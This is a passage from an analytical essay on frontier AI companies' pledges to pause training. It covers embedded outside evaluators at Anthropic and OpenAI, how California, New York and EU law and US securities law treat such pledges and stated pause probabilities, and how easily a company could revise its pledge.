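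The argument is useful even if nobody places these bets. Outsiders can use it to check whether a company's figures are consistent with one another as soon as the company publishes them, years before any trigger condition is met. If the figures are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, though consistent figures may still be badly wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most other checks require someone outside the company's control to know what is happening inside it. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that frontier companies give teams of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and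 committed Anthropic to giving this access regardless of what other companies did. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of tests also matters for pledges because a model can cross a threshold months before the public hears of it.

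An evaluator with an employee's access could check several things that outsiders now have to take on trust:

- whether the company ran the tests it promised, and whether it reported the results accurately
- when its staff first suspected a crossing, and how long the company then took to declare one
- whether a training run really stopped, and for how long
- what the training schedule looked like before the company announced a pause.

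The old schedule would settle whether Anthropic's November 2026 delay was a sacrifice or an ordinary gap between training runs. Evaluators would find it harder to judge whether the company would go through with a halt. They could see whether it had prepared for one or had budgeted as if training would never stop, but they couldn't observe a decision the board had yet to make. They also have no power to stop anything. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the evaluators' main job is to check that companies take enough time over safety.

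Anthropic began to put the proposal into practice within days. On 18 September it announced that it would work with Accenture, a consulting company, and that each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it is less obviously independent than a nonprofit.

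Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR started work inside the company in October. This went considerably further than METR's earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a one-month pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on a less redacted copy of Anthropic's February report and answers to more than two dozen questions, both carried over from a previous review.

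In covering the new arrangement, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stressed that the company can still make them redact some sensitive findings. Both descriptions fit the terms of METR's assessment of 5 November. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether the findings depended on it.

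Those terms could make a pause harder to verify. Anthropic lists "compute or training information" as commercially sensitive, and this is the information that would show whether training had stopped. METR might be able to publish only its conclusion, so readers would have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement, since METR wouldn't lose billions of dollars by reporting a crossing.

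The November assessment also tested independent measurement against a real threshold. Anthropic's research threshold concerns a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and AP (2026) reported that METR found the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could have been well below the threshold or well above it.

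On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts. Four days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. The assessment would have made a long delay harder to explain, but it may not have caused the declaration, because Anthropic had already warned investors that it might be about to meet the threshold.

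OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

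Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but judged that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because access depends on what each project needs. METR, for instance, will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR could probably tell whether that run had stopped, but an evaluator with access to only one run might not know if OpenAI had moved the work to another.

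### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union give some legal force to what a company writes about safety, but none of them requires a company to publish how likely it is to pause.

| Law | A pledge to pause | A stated chance of pausing | Changing the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company must comply with it if it is in its published framework | Must not be materially false or misleading | Allowed, with the new text and reasons published within 30 days |
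| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Signatories must not proceed while they judge the risks unacceptable | No duty to give one, but signatories must estimate when a model will reach the next risk tier | Allowed, with notice to the EU's AI Office within five business days |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that doesn't follow its own framework. A company that promises in its framework to halt development therefore breaks the law if it continues after the conditions for halting are met. The law also protects employees who report violations, which matters when the evidence is inside the company.

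However, a framework doesn't have to contain a promise to halt. A company worried about liability could leave the promise out or put it somewhere else. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Anthropic lists it beside the Responsible Scaling Policy on its transparency page. A promise that appears only in the scaling policy may therefore fall outside the duty to comply. If Anthropic lied about keeping such a promise, it could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

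That ban could also cover a stated probability. A company that published a 30% chance of pausing while its directors privately believed the chance was 2% would be at some legal risk. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest and careful estimate of 30% would be safe whether or not the company later paused.

The penalty is also small for the largest companies. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. A prosecutor might find several violations in one episode, but the fines would still be far smaller than the cost of a long pause.

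New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill in 2025, which would have banned large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not they had promised anything. Later amendments replaced the ban with duties close to California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's rules come closest to requiring a pause. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice of July 2025 gives them one way to show they have done this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take further measures before proceeding, which may include withholding or withdrawing the model. Each company sets its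 own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office.

The code also requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached, which is close to estimating the probability of a trigger. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. A company that can do this could equally well estimate the chance that it would pause once it had such a model, but the code doesn't require it to.

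Signing the code is voluntary, and breaking it is not an offense in itself. But a company that ignored its own framework would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission can fine providers that violate the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, which might be enough to influence a decision about whether to pause.

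All three laws let a company weaken its pledge. California gives the company up to 30 days after a material change to publish the new version, so outsiders may find out only after the company has acted on the change. A rule designed to protect people who rely on the pledge would require notice before the change took effect.

### Anthropic's listing and the securities rules

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its statements about safety became statements to investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

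Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. One listed risk was that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which is close to the usual trigger for a pause. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a risk warning can mislead investors if it describes a risk as merely hypothetical when it has already come about.

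Securities law therefore made it risky for Anthropic to delay telling investors that it had met its research threshold, even though its old safety policy had given it a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. It told them nine days before the listing.

The Supreme Court explained how section 11 applies to opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug companies. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it left investors three ways to sue, all of which could apply to a 30% chance of pausing:

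- The company didn't believe the figure. Its internal forecasts put the chance at 2%.
- The statement included a false fact. The company said the figure came from a vote of the board, but the board never voted.
- The company left out something about the basis for the figure that made it misleading. Nobody had done any analysis, or the directors had already agreed to carry on.

These tests compare the number with what the company knew and believed when publishing it. A court could find that a 30% forecast was dishonest even though no single outcome could show that it was inaccurate. Proving dishonesty would usually require internal documents. Omnicare also established that a company needn't disclose every fact that weighs against its stated opinion.

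A pledge can be dishonest in a similar way. In *Wharf* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a company committed securities fraud by selling an option to buy shares while secretly intending never to honor it. On the same reasoning, a company that promised investors it would halt, never intending to, might be liable before any trigger occurred. If the directors did intend to halt and later changed their minds, the original promise was not a lie.

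A 1995 law generally prevents shareholders from suing over a company's statements about the future, including management's plans, if the company labels them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, shareholders must prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false. The law doesn't protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for its prospectus. It may protect later statements, such as Amodei's promise on 30 November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. It wouldn't protect a false claim that a model has not crossed a threshold, because that claim is about the present.

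Amodei announced the six-week training delay in the same essay, eleven days after the listing. Whether the prospectus should have mentioned it would depend on when Anthropic made the decision and whether so short a delay would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading. A company that has never discussed its chance of pausing is therefore safer under that rule than one that publishes a careless figure. This helps explain why no developer has published its chance of pausing.

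Securities law is also poorly suited to enforcing a pledge to pause because it protects shareholders rather than the public. Shareholders can recover money they lost because a statement misled them, but a company that breaks its pledge and keeps training may well become more valuable. Its shareholders would have more reason to complain about an unexpected pause. If an accident followed the broken pledge and the share price fell, they might sue, but other people harmed in the accident would have no claim under securities law.

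### How accountable a revisable pledge is

The case for pledges is that they make it clear to everyone when to demand an explanation. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had deployed a model without adequate safeguards under its old policy, it would have attracted significant public scrutiny and possibly government intervention. They don't expect the same reaction if a company publishes a risk report that finds the danger unacceptable but justifies going ahead anyway. Critics would find it even harder to hold a company to a forecast that it has a 30% chance of pausing, because the company can continue after any event and point out that this was always the more likely outcome.

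One objection is that a company can escape a pledge too easily if it judges the trigger itself and can rewrite the text. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects a developer to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't. On this view, the company's judgment at the time decides what happens, and the pledge adds little. Mowshowitz would still like companies to honor thresholds they now think are mistaken, because a commitment is worth little if it holds only when the company agrees with it.

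Existing reviews don't fully answer this objection. Under Anthropic's February policy, a third party checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures. This review can establish whether Anthropic published a risk report on time, but not whether it should have paused.

An example with invented figures illustrates how much the weaknesses matter. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards and the company means to carry on. If the company has a 50% chance of rewriting its pledge first, and outsiders have a 40% chance of being able to prove the crossing when it doesn't, then outsiders can show a breach in only 20% of such cases.

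| | Company rewrites the pledge first | Outsiders can prove the crossing | Outsiders can show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Embedded evaluators | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Six months' notice of any weaker pledge | 10% | 40% | 36% |
| Both | 10% | 80% | 72% |

With these figures, evaluators and a notice period help about equally, and neither alone raises outsiders' chance of showing a breach to 50%. Anthropic has let evaluators in but can still put a new policy into effect the day it publishes it. Its current promises to delay also depend on evidence about competitors, which evaluators inside Anthropic can't supply.

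The reply is therefore largely right about existing pledges, but it is less convincing about pledges in general. A company could promise that no weaker version would take effect for six months, and could let METR decide whether the trigger had occurred. Even when a pledge is easy to revise, readers can compare its dated text with the next version, which is how outsiders know what Anthropic gave up in February 2026. If a company's directors privately lowered their chance of pausing from 30% to 5% and left the old figure on its website, outsiders would have no new figure to compare with it, and might learn of the change only from an evaluator or a lawsuit.
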